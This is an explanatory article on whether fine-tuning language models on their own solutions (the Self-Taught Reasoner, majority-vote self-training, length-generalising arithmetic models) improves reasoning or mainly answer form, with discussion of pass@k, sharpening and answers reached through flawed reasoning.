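# Does training language models on their own solutions improve reasoning, or mainly the form of the answers?

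## Self-generated solutions, and how to tell better reasoning from better presentation

Self-training means fine-tuning a language model on its own solutions. The best-known early example, the Self-Taught Reasoner (2022), keeps the solutions with right answers and trains on those. Self-training is attractive mostly because it costs less than having experts write worked solutions, which is slow. Test scores usually rise afterwards, but researchers disagree about why. A model that goes from 40% to 55% may be reasoning better, or it may be ending its answers in a form that the grading program can read.

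### Sampling and fine-tuning

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer ends. Because the draws are random, the same model can produce different solutions to the same question, where a solution means the written reasoning steps together with the final answer. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrees and tips 20% of the total. Two of three sampled solutions reach $108, while the other omits the appetizer and reaches $96.

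Those samples came from chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking the model to write its steps before its answer, usually after showing it a few worked examples. This doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that determine its probabilities). Neither does self-consistency, which means sampling many solutions and taking the most common final answer, here $108. On a test of school arithmetic, a 540-billion-parameter Google model scored 56.5% with one answer per question and 74.4% with self-consistency. Gains claimed for self-training should be compared with this large gain, which required no training.

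Temperature (T) controls how randomly the next token is sampled. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. T = 0.5 squares the probabilities, which favours tokens that were already likely, while T = 2 takes their square roots, which gives unlikely tokens a greater chance. As T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

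Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights in many small steps so that each token in the training texts becomes more probable given the tokens before it. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) write the objective as reducing the distance between the model's distribution over solutions and the distribution that the training texts came from. If the texts are the model's own samples, drawn at temperature 1 and neither filtered nor edited, the two distributions are the same from the start, so there is nothing to learn, apart from sampling noise.

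The training texts must therefore differ from what the model would write anyway. Often this is done with an answer filter, which keeps only the generated solutions whose final answer is correct. Huang and colleagues keep the solutions that agree with the majority answer, which requires no known answers. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, don't check the solutions, but they sample at a changed temperature and cut off unlikely tokens.

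Many methods start from seed data, which consists of human-written solutions. The fair comparison for these methods is seed-only fine-tuning, in which the same model trains only on the seed data. This comparison is needed to tell what the model's own solutions added. Other projects use pipeline-generated data, which consists of solutions written by other models or an automatic process and usually filtered before training. When a stronger model writes the solutions, they can teach the trained model methods it lacked.

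### The tests

Papers on this question often use four test sets. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems like the restaurant bill, and MATH contains competition math problems. Many papers use a 500-problem subset of MATH called MATH500. CommonsenseQA has questions about everyday knowledge with five options each. LiveCodeBench has programming problems at three difficulty levels. Its versions cover successive periods, and version 6 has problems from February to May 2025.

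For the first three, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the stored one, ignoring the steps. For LiveCodeBench, a program runs the submitted code against tests.

### What a higher score can mean

One possibility is that training changes only the surface form of the answers, meaning their wording, layout, length and format. A model may work out the correct answer and still score zero because it ran past the length limit or put the answer where the grader does not check. Training on finished, uniformly formatted solutions fixes these problems, so the score rises even though the model's arithmetic has not improved.

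Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. Most of the papers reported a score for the untrained model far below the figure in official releases or standardised evaluations. In quite a few cases the untrained model, correctly evaluated, beat the trained one. The fixes were simple: the right answer format, better extraction of answers, the recommended temperature, an equal length limit, and a few worked examples in the prompt. The seven papers are not about fine-tuning on saved solutions, but underrating the baseline exaggerates the gain from any training method.

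A gain can also come from selection, where the model already reached the right answer in some of its samples before this training, and the training makes such samples more common. Selection overlaps with sharpening, which means raising the probability of outputs that were already likely. They differ because a likely answer can be wrong.

The strongest interpretation is that training gave the model new ability, so that it solves problems the untrained model failed even with many samples. *Beyond Compression* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds the complication of memorisation. If test problems have leaked into the training data, a model can reproduce answers it never worked out, and its results can seem to support any of the other interpretations.

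### Counting over many samples

Telling selection from new ability takes more than one sample per problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. If each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, generate n samples for a problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

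pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n include no correct one. (Putting the observed share c/n into the simpler formula gives a biased estimate.) The score for a test set is the average over its problems, and that average can hide a lot. A model scoring 40% might have a 40% chance on every question, or it might always solve two questions in five and never the rest. In the first case pass@8 is 98%, in the second it is still 40%.

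Suppose a model's samples give the right answer to a question 40% of the time and two wrong answers 35% and 25% of the time. Pass@1 is 40%, and pass@8 is 1 − 0.6^8, about 98%. A vote is almost always right if it uses enough samples, because the right answer is the most common one. With 32 samples, the number Huang and colleagues drew per question, the vote would be right only a little more than half the time. With a thousand samples, it would be right about 97% of the time.

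Sharpening raises the untrained model's distribution to a power α greater than 1 and renormalises it, as *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) describes. Squaring the three probabilities gives 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.0625, which add up to 0.345, so the right answer's probability rises from 40% to 0.16/0.345, or 46%. The fourth power would raise it to 58%. Sharpening can work well without any training. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), this kind of sampling gave single-answer results on par with a leading reinforcement-learning method.

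Then swap two of the numbers, so that the right answer has 35% and a wrong one 40%.

| | Right answer at 40% | Right answer at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest wrong answer | 35% | 40% |
| Pass@1 | 40% | 35% |
| Pass@8 | 98% | 97% |
| Vote over many samples | right | wrong |
| Right answer after squaring | 46% | 35.5% |
| Strongest wrong answer after squaring | 35.5% | 46% |

Pass@8 hardly changes, but the majority vote now fails, and it becomes more likely to fail as samples are added. Training on majority answers would help the model on the first question and harm it on the second. An answer filter would help on both because it removes wrong solutions, however common they are.

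For simplicity, the table applies the power to final answers, while published power-sampling methods apply it to whole solutions. Under those methods, a wrong answer with one very likely derivation can overtake a right answer whose probability is spread over many derivations, so whole-solution sharpening and voting can favor different answers.

### Evidence that separates the readings

The easiest control is to find the best decoding temperature for the untrained model. If changing the temperature recovers the gain, the training was unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues ran this check on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on its own programs, which had not been checked for correctness. The untrained model scored between 41.3% and 43.5% on LiveCodeBench version 6 across temperatures, and the trained one scored 55.3%. Temperature therefore does not explain the gain, but selection still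 might explain it, because a single temperature applies equally to every token, whereas training can sharpen the probabilities at some points in a program and leave them broad at others.

The best temperature also depends on k. For one 679-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 worked best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied samples help when only one of the 100 has to be right. Comparing two models at the same temperature can therefore favour either one.

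Pass@k at large k helps distinguish selection from new ability. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with several reinforcement-learning methods. On MATH500, pass@1 rose from 34.5% to about 75%, while pass@256 was 96% to 97% before and after. The model could already solve nearly all of those problems given enough attempts, so the gain was in selection, perhaps with some improvement in presentation. Results can differ on harder problems. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a stronger model's solutions and tested it on 60 problems from the AIME, a difficult American competition. The model had 224 attempts per problem, spread across the original wording, paraphrases, versions with altered numbers, and translations. The share of problems it solved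 at least once rose from 47% to 77%. That is good evidence of new ability, though the training solutions were not the model's own.

When k, the number of samples per problem, is large, a model can get credit for lucky guesses. Someone choosing at random among CommonsenseQA's five options would be right at least once in eight tries 83% of the time. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) collected the problems that a model solved after repeated self-training but had missed after its first round of fine-tuning. Given up to 64 samples, the first-round model solved nearly all of them. This is weak evidence that it could already reason through the multiple-choice questions, but much stronger evidence for competition mathematics and code, where blind guesses seldom succeed. Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions. Of 25 GSM8K questions that the untrained model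 got right less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one correct sample with a sound chain of reasoning.

A fall in pass@k at large k also needs careful interpretation. A trained model tends to write less varied solutions, so more of its 256 samples repeat one another. It can therefore score lower than the untrained model even if its typical solution is much better.

The remaining evidence is transfer, meaning a gain on a dataset or subject not used in training. Transfer suggests better reasoning because better arithmetic should help anywhere, while layout habits from one test often do not fit another. This inference is weaker when both tests require answers in the same form, because a model that has learned on GSM8K to finish its solution and state a number plainly will probably score higher on other mathematics tests too. A failure to transfer does not show that the model learned nothing,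 since a real skill can be narrow. Rewording the same problem is a milder test of transfer. When Li and colleagues posed each problem in three paraphrases, with 16 samples apiece, the 4-billion-parameter model solved all three versions of 26% of problems before fine-tuning and 58% after.

### Whether selection counts as better reasoning

If the evidence points to selection, then in Yue and colleagues' view the model's reasoning capacity has not grown, because the trained model reaches only what the untrained one could reach. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) likewise start their theoretical account of sharpening, *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, from the premise that self-improvement cannot create information that the model does not already hold. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) points out that if sharpening explains the gains, better sampling could deliver the same improvements,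 and progress would level off at a limit set by the original training.

On the other side, greater reliability can be counted as better reasoning. Most teachers would say that a student who goes from solving a type of problem four times in ten to nine times in ten has improved at it, even though the student could already do it. Reliability also compounds over many steps. If a problem needs 20 correct steps in a row and the model gets each one right 50% of the time, it solves the problem about once in a million attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. The model could already do each step, but it now often solves a problem it almost never solved before, and pass@k would show a new ability at any practical k.

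Much of the disagreement is therefore about k, the number of samples. Li and Liu observe that a language model gives some probability to a vast range of token sequences, so the claim that "it could already produce this" means little without a stated budget. They propose the term accessible support for the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within a finite budget of samples and search. They call training elicitation if it shifts probability within that set, and creation if it enlarges the set. The set's boundary depends on the model, the decoding settings, the grader and the budget. If an untrained model solves a problem once in 2,000 samples, a study with k = 256 will probably count the solution as a new ability after training, while a study with k = 10,000 will almost certainly count it as elicitation.

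## Self-Taught Reasoner: training on solutions that reach the right answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (*STaR*, 2022) built the Self-Taught Reasoner from GPT-J, a publicly available model with 6 billion parameters. They started with ten worked examples and thousands of questions that had known answers but no worked solutions.

### The training loop

The loop begins with chain-of-thought prompting. Zelikman and colleagues put the ten examples before each training question, and GPT-J writes one solution in the same style, using greedy decoding. The researchers apply the answer filter and fine-tune GPT-J on the solutions that pass. The fine-tuned model then attempts all the questions again, and its correct solutions become the next training set. The loop repeats until the score stops rising.

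Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting (learning the quirks of particular training examples), so it uses the previous model's solutions but not its weights. The first round lasts 40 training steps and each later round is 20% longer than the one before, so round 30 takes about 7,900 steps.

On its own, this loop stalls because questions that the model never solves never enter the training set. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added a step called rationalization, in which the model tries each failed question again with the correct answer in the prompt. For CommonsenseQA, the word "CORRECT" follows the right option. If the new solution reaches that answer, it joins the training set with the hint removed. *ExPO* (2025) adapts the idea to reinforcement learning on hard problems, using solutions that a model wrote with the answer in view as good examples.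 Such solutions often contain more correct steps than the model's unaided attempts, and they stay close to its usual phrasing.

### Why the loop approximates reinforcement learning

Let p(s|x) be the probability that the model writes solution s to question x. Let R(s) be 1 if s ends in the correct answer and 0 if it does not. The chance that a sampled solution is correct is

J = Σ p(s|x) R(s),

where the sum runs over all possible solutions. Training raises J by moving the weights along its gradient, ∇J, the direction in which J increases fastest. R(s) does not depend on the weights, and the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, so

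∇J = Σ p(s|x) R(s) ∇log p(s|x).

The factor p(s|x) makes this an average over the model's own samples. A program can estimate it by sampling solutions, dropping the wrong ones (R = 0) and following ∇log p(s|x) for the others. Fine-tuning on a solution follows the same direction, so filtering by answer and then fine-tuning is close to the reinforcement-learning method known as policy gradient. Zelikman and colleagues note that their method differs in using one greedy solution instead of random samples, and in taking many training steps on the same batch, although the formula requires fresh samples whenever the weights change.

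The formula gives little weight to questions the model seldom solves. If the model solves one question 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, correct samples for the first turn up 90 times as often. With greedy decoding, a question counts fully if its one solution is right and not at all if it is wrong, even if a third of random samples would be right. In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) maximise the logarithm of J instead. Its gradient is ∇J divided by J, which gives each question equal weight. They regard the Self-Taught Reasoner as a biased version of their method that underweights difficult questions when the hint also fails. Their procedure, TRICE, stores the latest correct solution to each question and trains on it again if the newest attempt is wrong.

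Without hints, GPT-J trains only on solutions that the current model already writes at the first attempt. This sharpens the model on the questions it has solved, and its score on new questions can rise only if that practice carries over.

### Results on everyday questions and word problems

Zelikman and colleagues compared the procedure with prompting and with fine-tuning GPT-J to give answers without any steps. The scores are percentages of questions answered correctly.

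| GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted for the answer alone | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned on bare answers | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| Self-Taught Reasoner without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| Self-Taught Reasoner with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

Self-Taught Reasoner's 72.5% on CommonsenseQA is close to the 73.0% of GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger, fine-tuned on answers alone. People score 89%. With 1,221 questions, each model's score has a sampling error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the gap to GPT-3 is too small to show a real difference. The Self-Taught Reasoner figures also come from its best training round, which makes them slightly too high.

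Training on its own solutions raised GPT-J's accuracy from 36.6% to 72.5%, but fine-tuning on bare answers, with no written steps, reached 60.0%, about two-thirds of that gain. The model trained on bare answers probably learned which kinds of options tend to be counted as correct in the dataset. At most the remaining 12.5 points can be attributed to the written solutions with any confidence.

Part of that remainder depended on whether the fine-tuning texts included the example prompts. The no-hint version scored 60.9% without them, less than a point ahead of fine-tuning on answers alone, and 68.8% with them. With hints, including the prompts raised the score from 69.9% to 72.5%. The ten examples carry no information about the test questions, yet including them added 7.9 points to the no-hint version, about twice the 3.7 points that hints added when the prompts were included. One possible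 reason is that the examples kept the style consistent. Zelikman and colleagues noticed that when the model generated solutions without the examples in view, later rounds drifted away from the style of the originals.

The most important missing comparison is GPT-J fine-tuned on human-written solutions. GSM8K includes such solutions for its training questions, and crowdworkers had already written explanations for CommonsenseQA in an earlier project. Phan and colleagues later ran this comparison on GSM8K, and their method, TRICE, beat both fine-tuning on human-written solutions and the Self-Taught Reasoner. A model's own solutions can therefore be better training material than people's, but this result is for TRICE. Unlike the Self-Taught Reasoner, TRICE gives hard questions more weight and also learns from wrong solutions.

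On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.7%, or about 100 more correct answers out of 1,319. Lucky guesses can explain little of that gain. Before training, chain-of-thought prompting scored no better than asking for the answer alone, so GPT-J had almost no usable method for these problems. Hints made no clear difference. They supplied solutions to only 0.5% of the training questions, and accuracy with them was only 0.6 points higher, or about eight test questions.

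The GSM8K results also show signs of memorisation. The last no-hint model trained on its own correct solutions to 25.0% of the training questions but solved only 10.1% of the test questions. On CommonsenseQA the two figures were 69.7% and 68.8%. The GSM8K loop ran for 36 rounds, and a model that has trained on its solution to a question will probably solve that question again in the next round. The growth of the training set therefore exaggerates how much the model had learned.

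### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Filtering by answer relies on the assumption that a solution with the right answer probably has sound steps, which is weak for multiple choice. Suppose a model either works out the answer or guesses at random among the five options. To score 36.6%, it would have to work out about 21% of the questions and guess another 16% correctly, so 43% of the solutions that passed the filter in the first round would rest on lucky guesses. At a score of 68.8%, the share would fall to 11%. Simple word-similarity rules score about 30% on CommonsenseQA, so a model can also beat random guessing without sound reasoning.

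Zelikman and colleagues collected solutions from their CommonsenseQA experiments that reached the correct answer through bad reasoning. Some only restate the question. Asked what someone might get from learning about science, the model wrote that learning about science would increase knowledge and chose "increased knowledge". Others make a true but irrelevant remark. Asked where a small dog would bark at a squirrel that had run home, the model observed that squirrels are not small dogs and chose "tree".

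The researchers ran experiments in which they left some hints in the training texts. In one question, a man buys coffee and waits for his wife to arrive from France. The model argued that he must be at the airport, then answered "train station", the option the answer key counts as correct. It had learned that the hinted option is always the right answer, whatever argument comes before it.

Even with ordinary hints, many solutions are poor. Zelikman and colleagues printed a random sample and wrote that the typical argument "resembles template-matching more than reasoning". One solution to a question about where a town's courthouse usually stands discusses state capitals and then concludes "center of town". Yet adding hinted solutions raised the CommonsenseQA score by 3.7 points, probably because they gave the model the correct answers to questions it had missed. The bare-answer baseline shows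 how much those answers help without any reasoning.

Flawed solutions reach the right answer by luck less often in mathematics, but it still happens. When a GSM8K solution took far fewer calculation steps than the human-written one, the model had usually made mistakes and reached the right number by accident. Occasionally it had found a valid shortcut. For example, in one problem a van carries 180 bottles of various kinds and leaves half of each kind at the first house. The human solution works through each kind separately, while the model halves 180.

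Recent models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning on harder mathematics. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human checkers examined answers to 146 olympiad problems by models whose training had rewarded correct final answers. The models got 117 right, but only 49.6% of those answers rested on sound reasoning. In one group of 31 problems, they answered 13 correctly, all with unsound reasoning. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), the AI model Claude checked solutions that reached the right answer, written by a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and judged 26.28% of them flawed. That figure is less certain because an AI judge also makes mistakes.

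*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts the errors in such solutions into four kinds, which are not equally serious. Some errors cannot affect the answer, as when a model finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks for the absolute value. Some solutions skip a necessary check, such as whether a divisor might be zero, but still reach the right answer because the check would have passed. Others use an invalid method that happens to produce the right number. In the last kind, the "miracle steps" of the title, the solution jumps from broken reasoning to a correct expression. Training on any of these solutions rewards the faulty steps along with the answer, so some later methods check the steps too.

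Zelikman and colleagues found the same weakness when they tried to enlarge the training set by sampling at higher temperatures. Temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 consistently gave worse models than greedy decoding without hints. The more varied attempts included more solutions that reached the correct answer through incorrect reasoning, and on addition the written working degenerated into nonsense. They also tried starting the loop with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, but it failed even on arithmetic. The model must solve problems more often than chance in the first round, or the filter has nothing useful to select.

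The researchers ran a small rating study to see whether the reasoning itself improved. They chose 50 CommonsenseQA questions that GPT-J answered correctly both before and after self-training, and collected a human-written explanation for each. Twenty crowdworkers each ranked the human explanation and the model's two explanations for ten questions by how well they justified the answer. They were 30% more likely to rank the self-trained model's explanation above the original model's than the reverse (p = 0.039), which is about 113 against 87 in 200 comparisons.

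This is modest evidence of better explanations, and it may partly reflect their form. Many of the original model's explanations only stated the answer, while the self-trained model usually added a supporting sentence. The raters were also 74% more likely to prefer the self-trained model's explanations to the human ones, but the human explanations were a poor standard. In one, the reason given for fungus growing in caves was that rivers flow through valleys.

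### Longer additions

Addition is a stricter test, because a program can check every digit and a wrong step nearly always gives a wrong sum. Zelikman and colleagues had GPT-J write out the working column by column, including the carries. With example prompts alone, it solved less than 1% of two-digit sums. After one round of training with hints, it solved 32%. After 16 rounds, it solved 89.5% of sums of one to five digits, compared with 76.3% for GPT-J fine-tuned on 10,000 sums with answers but no working. Without hints, the model made little progress on n-digit sums until it was good at sums with n − 1 digits.

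After the researchers added longer sums to the training, the model solved many sums of 9 and 10 digits, lengths it had never trained on. This is closer to a new ability than any CommonsenseQA result, but the method still relied on correct answers supplied from outside to filter the model's solutions.

Zhang and Parkes (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, taught a 582-million-parameter model to add numbers of up to six digits, both directly and by steps that shorten the problem one digit at a time. They gave it no correct answers for longer sums. Instead, the model shortened each problem repeatedly, guessed the full answer after each step and took a majority vote over the guesses. It then trained to give that answer directly. Over repeated rounds, it learned to add numbers as long as 29 digits with over 98% accuracy. The training eventually failed because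 of what Zhang and Parkes call error avalanching, in which each round trains on the previous round's mistakes and adds more.

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) went much further in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, using a model of only 14 million parameters trained from scratch. A model trained on sums of up to n digits can often manage n + 1, and their method uses this. In each round, the model answers 50,000 sums one digit longer than before, and the researchers add its answers to the training set without checking them against the correct answers.

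| Task | Correct answers supplied up to | Reached | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with digits reversed | 16 digits | about 100 digits | none |
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | about 75 digits | length |
| Multiplication | 5 by 5 digits | 9 by 9 digits | length and vote |
| Shortest path through a maze | 9 moves | 30 moves | vote |

Reversed addition writes the units digit first, so each new digit depends on two digits of the question and a carry, which makes the task easy to extend to longer sums. Ordinary addition writes the leading digit first, so the model must account for carries it has not yet written down. Without a filter, accuracy on ordinary addition collapsed after a few rounds. Most of the wrong answers were too short, so Lee and colleagues discarded any answer more than two digits shorter than the longest one in its batch. With this filter, accuracy stayed above 98% for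 sums of up to 70 digits after 60 rounds.

On multiplication, the model wrote out intermediate steps but got only 13.7% of 6-by-6-digit problems right after seven unfiltered rounds. The researchers then trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed. On 5-by-6-digit problems, the five models averaged 31% accuracy, while 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. Neither filter uses the correct answers, but the length filter relies on the researchers' knowledge that longer problems have longer answers.

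This is the clearest case so far of self-training producing a new ability. A lucky guess is impossible in practice, because even a model that got each digit of a 75-digit answer right 80% of the time would produce the whole answer only about once in 19 million tries. Its pass@k would be close to zero at any practical k.

Memorisation cannot explain the result either, since the model never saw a correct answer of that length except its own. Lee and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned to carry or had only learned typical sums. A carry passes through a column only if the column's two digits add to 9, which happens in about one column in ten. Long chains of carries therefore almost never occur in random sums, so they built test sums with chains of every length up to 20. After ten rounds, with training sums of up to 19 digits, the reversed-addition model was nearly perfect on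 all of them. The ordinary-addition model fell to 80% on the longest chains, so it had learned the carry rule less completely.

Some of this gain may be a matter of form. If a model fails on longer sums because it stops too early, self-training may partly teach it to keep writing. But the model must also match up the right columns in longer numbers, because an answer with the right length and wrong digits still counts as wrong.

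*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that similar growth occurs in a small one-layer model that must track an object through a sequence of rearrangements, writing down its position after each one. Ordinary training on short sequences extends the model's range only by a constant factor. If the model instead trains on its own solutions to sequences of length 2^k, it can then solve sequences of length 2^(k+1). Repeating this doubles the range each time, up to the longest sequence the set-up allows. The proof covers one artificial family of tasks, and each doubling requires the model to already solve sequences somewhat longer than those it trained on.

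Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, showed that this training can stall when that margin is too small. They trained a model of about the same size on sums of three to seven digits and applied the one-digit schedule and the length filter. The model learned nine-digit sums in the first round and nothing longer in 16 rounds. From ten digits on, most of its answers were wrong, and the length filter could not remove wrong sums of the correct length.

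Models got past this limit when trained on long sums built from short ones. If a model answers 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77, joining the pieces gives 1133 + 2244 = 3377. This fails when a carry crosses the join, so a filter removes those cases. With this training, the same starting models that had stalled at nine digits reached 23, with at least 97% accuracy at every length.

The method also allows a direct comparison between training and extra help at test time. In Shin and colleagues' main run, a program split sums of 8 to 23 digits into blocks for the untrained starting model, then joined its answers. Only 23.2% of the results were right, because joining loses any carry between blocks. After training, the model solved 93.7% in one pass, including sums with such carries, which the filter had removed from its training set. Training therefore let it solve sums that the starting model could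 not solve even with the program's help.

Their results on Bash pipelines, which are chains of text-processing commands, were different. The starting model, trained on single commands, solved 5.2% of pipelines of two to six commands in one pass, and self-training on joined commands raised this to 88.1%. But the starting model solved 94.9% when it wrote each command separately and a program joined them. Here self-training mostly taught the model to do in one pass what it could already do step by step.

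## Training a 540-billion-parameter model on its own majority answers

Huang and colleagues replaced the Self-Taught Reasoner's answer key with a majority vote among the model's own answers. They tested prompting, voting and self-training all on PaLM-540B, a Google model about 90 times the size of GPT-J.

### From votes to training texts

PaLM generated 32 solutions to each training question at temperature 0.7. Huang and colleagues took the most common final answer as the label and kept every solution that reached it. For the restaurant bill, this method would keep the $108 solutions and drop the $96 one. Nobody checks whether the label is correct, so if most of the solutions had left out the appetizer, the model would have trained on that mistake.

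The vote also determines how much each question counts, because every solution that agrees with the majority answer goes into the training set. A question with 30 agreeing solutions adds three times as many solutions as one with 10. On the GSM8K training questions, answers with more votes were more often correct, so wrong answers usually added fewer solutions.

Each solution then became four training texts, to keep the model from overfitting to one prompt or answer style.

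| The text begins with | The model learns to write |
|---|---|
| Worked examples with steps, then the question | The full solution |
| Examples with bare answers, then the question | The answer alone |
| The question and "Let's think step by step" | The full solution |
| The question alone | The answer alone |

The questions came from GSM8K and five other datasets. DROP has reading passages with questions about numbers, and ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA have multiple-choice science questions. In ANLI-A2 and ANLI-A3, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

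### One answer after training, 32 votes before

The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly, with chain-of-thought prompting throughout.

| | Before: one answer | Before: vote | After: one answer | After: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5 | 74.4 | 73.5 | 82.1 |
| DROP | 70.6 | 78.2 | 76.2 | 83.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 85.2 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 89.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.4 | 90.0 | 93.0 | 94.4 |
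| ANLI-A2 | 58.9 | 64.5 | 65.3 | 66.5 |
| ANLI-A3 | 60.6 | 63.4 | 67.3 | 67.9 |

On GSM8K, majority voting raised the original model's score by 17.9 points, and training raised its single-answer score by 17.0 points. Much of the gain therefore comes from the trained model tending to give at its first attempt the kind of answer it would previously have reached by majority vote. This reduces the compute needed to use the model. A vote over five answers from the trained model scored higher than a vote over 32 from the original.

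Voting still helps after training, and it scores 7.7 points higher than voting did before, a gain of about 100 GSM8K questions. Copying the old vote cannot explain this gain because the test questions were not in the training set, so the model must have carried something over from other questions. Perhaps a sound method often won the vote on the training questions, and practice then made it more common on test questions where a wrong method had been slightly ahead, which would still be selection. Huang and colleagues report no pass@k scores, so their results do not show whether the model could already solve those 100 questions in some of its samples before this training.

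On ANLI-A3, training raised the model's score from 55.8% to 66.9% when it gave the answer alone, and from 60.6% to 67.3% when it wrote out its steps. Writing out the steps hardly helped after training, so the model probably learned mostly which label tends to go with which kind of sentence pair. On GSM8K, by contrast, the trained model scored only 32.2% without steps.

The best temperature for voting rose from 0.7 before training to 1.2 after. Huang and colleagues think the reason is lower entropy, meaning the trained model puts its probability on fewer options. It then needs more randomness to write solutions different enough for a useful vote. If training had only sharpened each token's probabilities, this shift would correspond to raising them to a power of about 1.7.

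### Bare answers and invented questions

Training on answers without written steps raised the GSM8K score with chain-of-thought prompting from 56.5% to 61.6%, while training on all four formats raised it to 73.5%. About 5 of the 17 points gained therefore did not depend on training with written steps. That share was much larger for GPT-J on CommonsenseQA, although there the answers without steps came from the answer key.

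Huang and colleagues also had PaLM write its own training questions. Each prompt listed a few questions, in random order, from a set of ten real GSM8K questions. The model continued the list, and the researchers kept the new questions on which its votes strongly agreed. Training on these raised the single-answer score to 66.2% and the voted score to 78.1%. Ten human-written questions and the model's own output were therefore enough to produce more than half of the single-answer gain.

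Smaller models gained even more from PaLM-540B's solutions. A 62-billion-parameter version rose from 29.7% to 57.4%, slightly above the 540-billion-parameter model before self-training, and an 8-billion-parameter version rose from 5.0% to 33.4%. These two models learned from a stronger model's solutions, so their gains are weak evidence about self-training.

None of the experiments fine-tunes PaLM on the human-written solutions in GSM8K, so the results cannot show whether the model's own solutions were better training material than the human-written ones.

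### Six unseen tasks

To test transfer, Huang and colleagues trained one model on questions from all six datasets and evaluated it on six other tasks. The scores are for single answers with chain-of-thought prompting.

| Task | Content | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQUA | Algebra, multiple choice | 35.8 | 39.0 | 3.2 |
| SVAMP | School arithmetic | 79.0 | 82.8 | 3.8 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no general knowledge | 75.3 | 77.8 | 2.5 |
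| ANLI-A1 | Sentence pairs | 68.8 | 79.2 | 10.4 |
| RTE | Sentence pairs | 79.1 | 80.1 | 1.0 |
| MNLI, matched | Sentence pairs | 72.0 | 81.8 | 9.8 |
| MNLI, mismatched | Sentence pairs | 74.0 | 82.2 | 8.2 |

Every score rose, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the model's overall reasoning ability improved. But the largest gains came on tasks of the same kind as the training tasks. ANLI-A1 is an easier part of the same dataset as ANLI-A2 and ANLI-A3, and MNLI has the same three possible answers. The prompts for both also contained the same worked examples as those for the ANLI training questions.

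Huang and colleagues name AQUA, StrategyQA and RTE as the tasks that differ most from the training data, and these gained 1.0 to 3.2 points. RTE is the most informative of the three because, like ANLI-A1 and MNLI, it tests whether one sentence follows from another, but it has its own worked examples and only two possible answers. It gained one point, or three questions out of 277. If the model had become much better at judging sentence pairs, RTE should have gained more. Some of the improvement on ANLI-A1 and MNLI probably came from familiarity with their prompt and with the third option, "it is not possible to tell".

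### Weaker and newer models

The method did little for UL2, a public Google model with 20 billion parameters. Its GSM8K score rose from 5.4% to 6.1% with a single answer and from 6.4% to 7.9% with a majority vote, and no score on the six datasets moved by more than 1.5 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that larger models have more implicit reasoning for the method to draw on. For GSM8K, wrong labels are a simpler explanation, since nearly all the training labels are wrong if the majority vote is right on only about 6% of questions.

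Newer models start with higher accuracy and gain less from this training. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of training models to prefer some of their own solutions over others. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to prefer solutions whose answers had more votes raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 84.2% to 85.7%. Voting over eight samples without training gave 89.6%, so training achieved 1.5 of the 5.4 points gained by voting, a much smaller share than PaLM's.

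They also found that popular answers can rest on bad reasoning. On GPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice science test, many of Llama's solutions had faulty steps even though their answers were popular and correct. Training on the model's judgments of its own steps raised its GPQA score from 32.4% to 35.5%, while training on the votes raised it to 33.7%.

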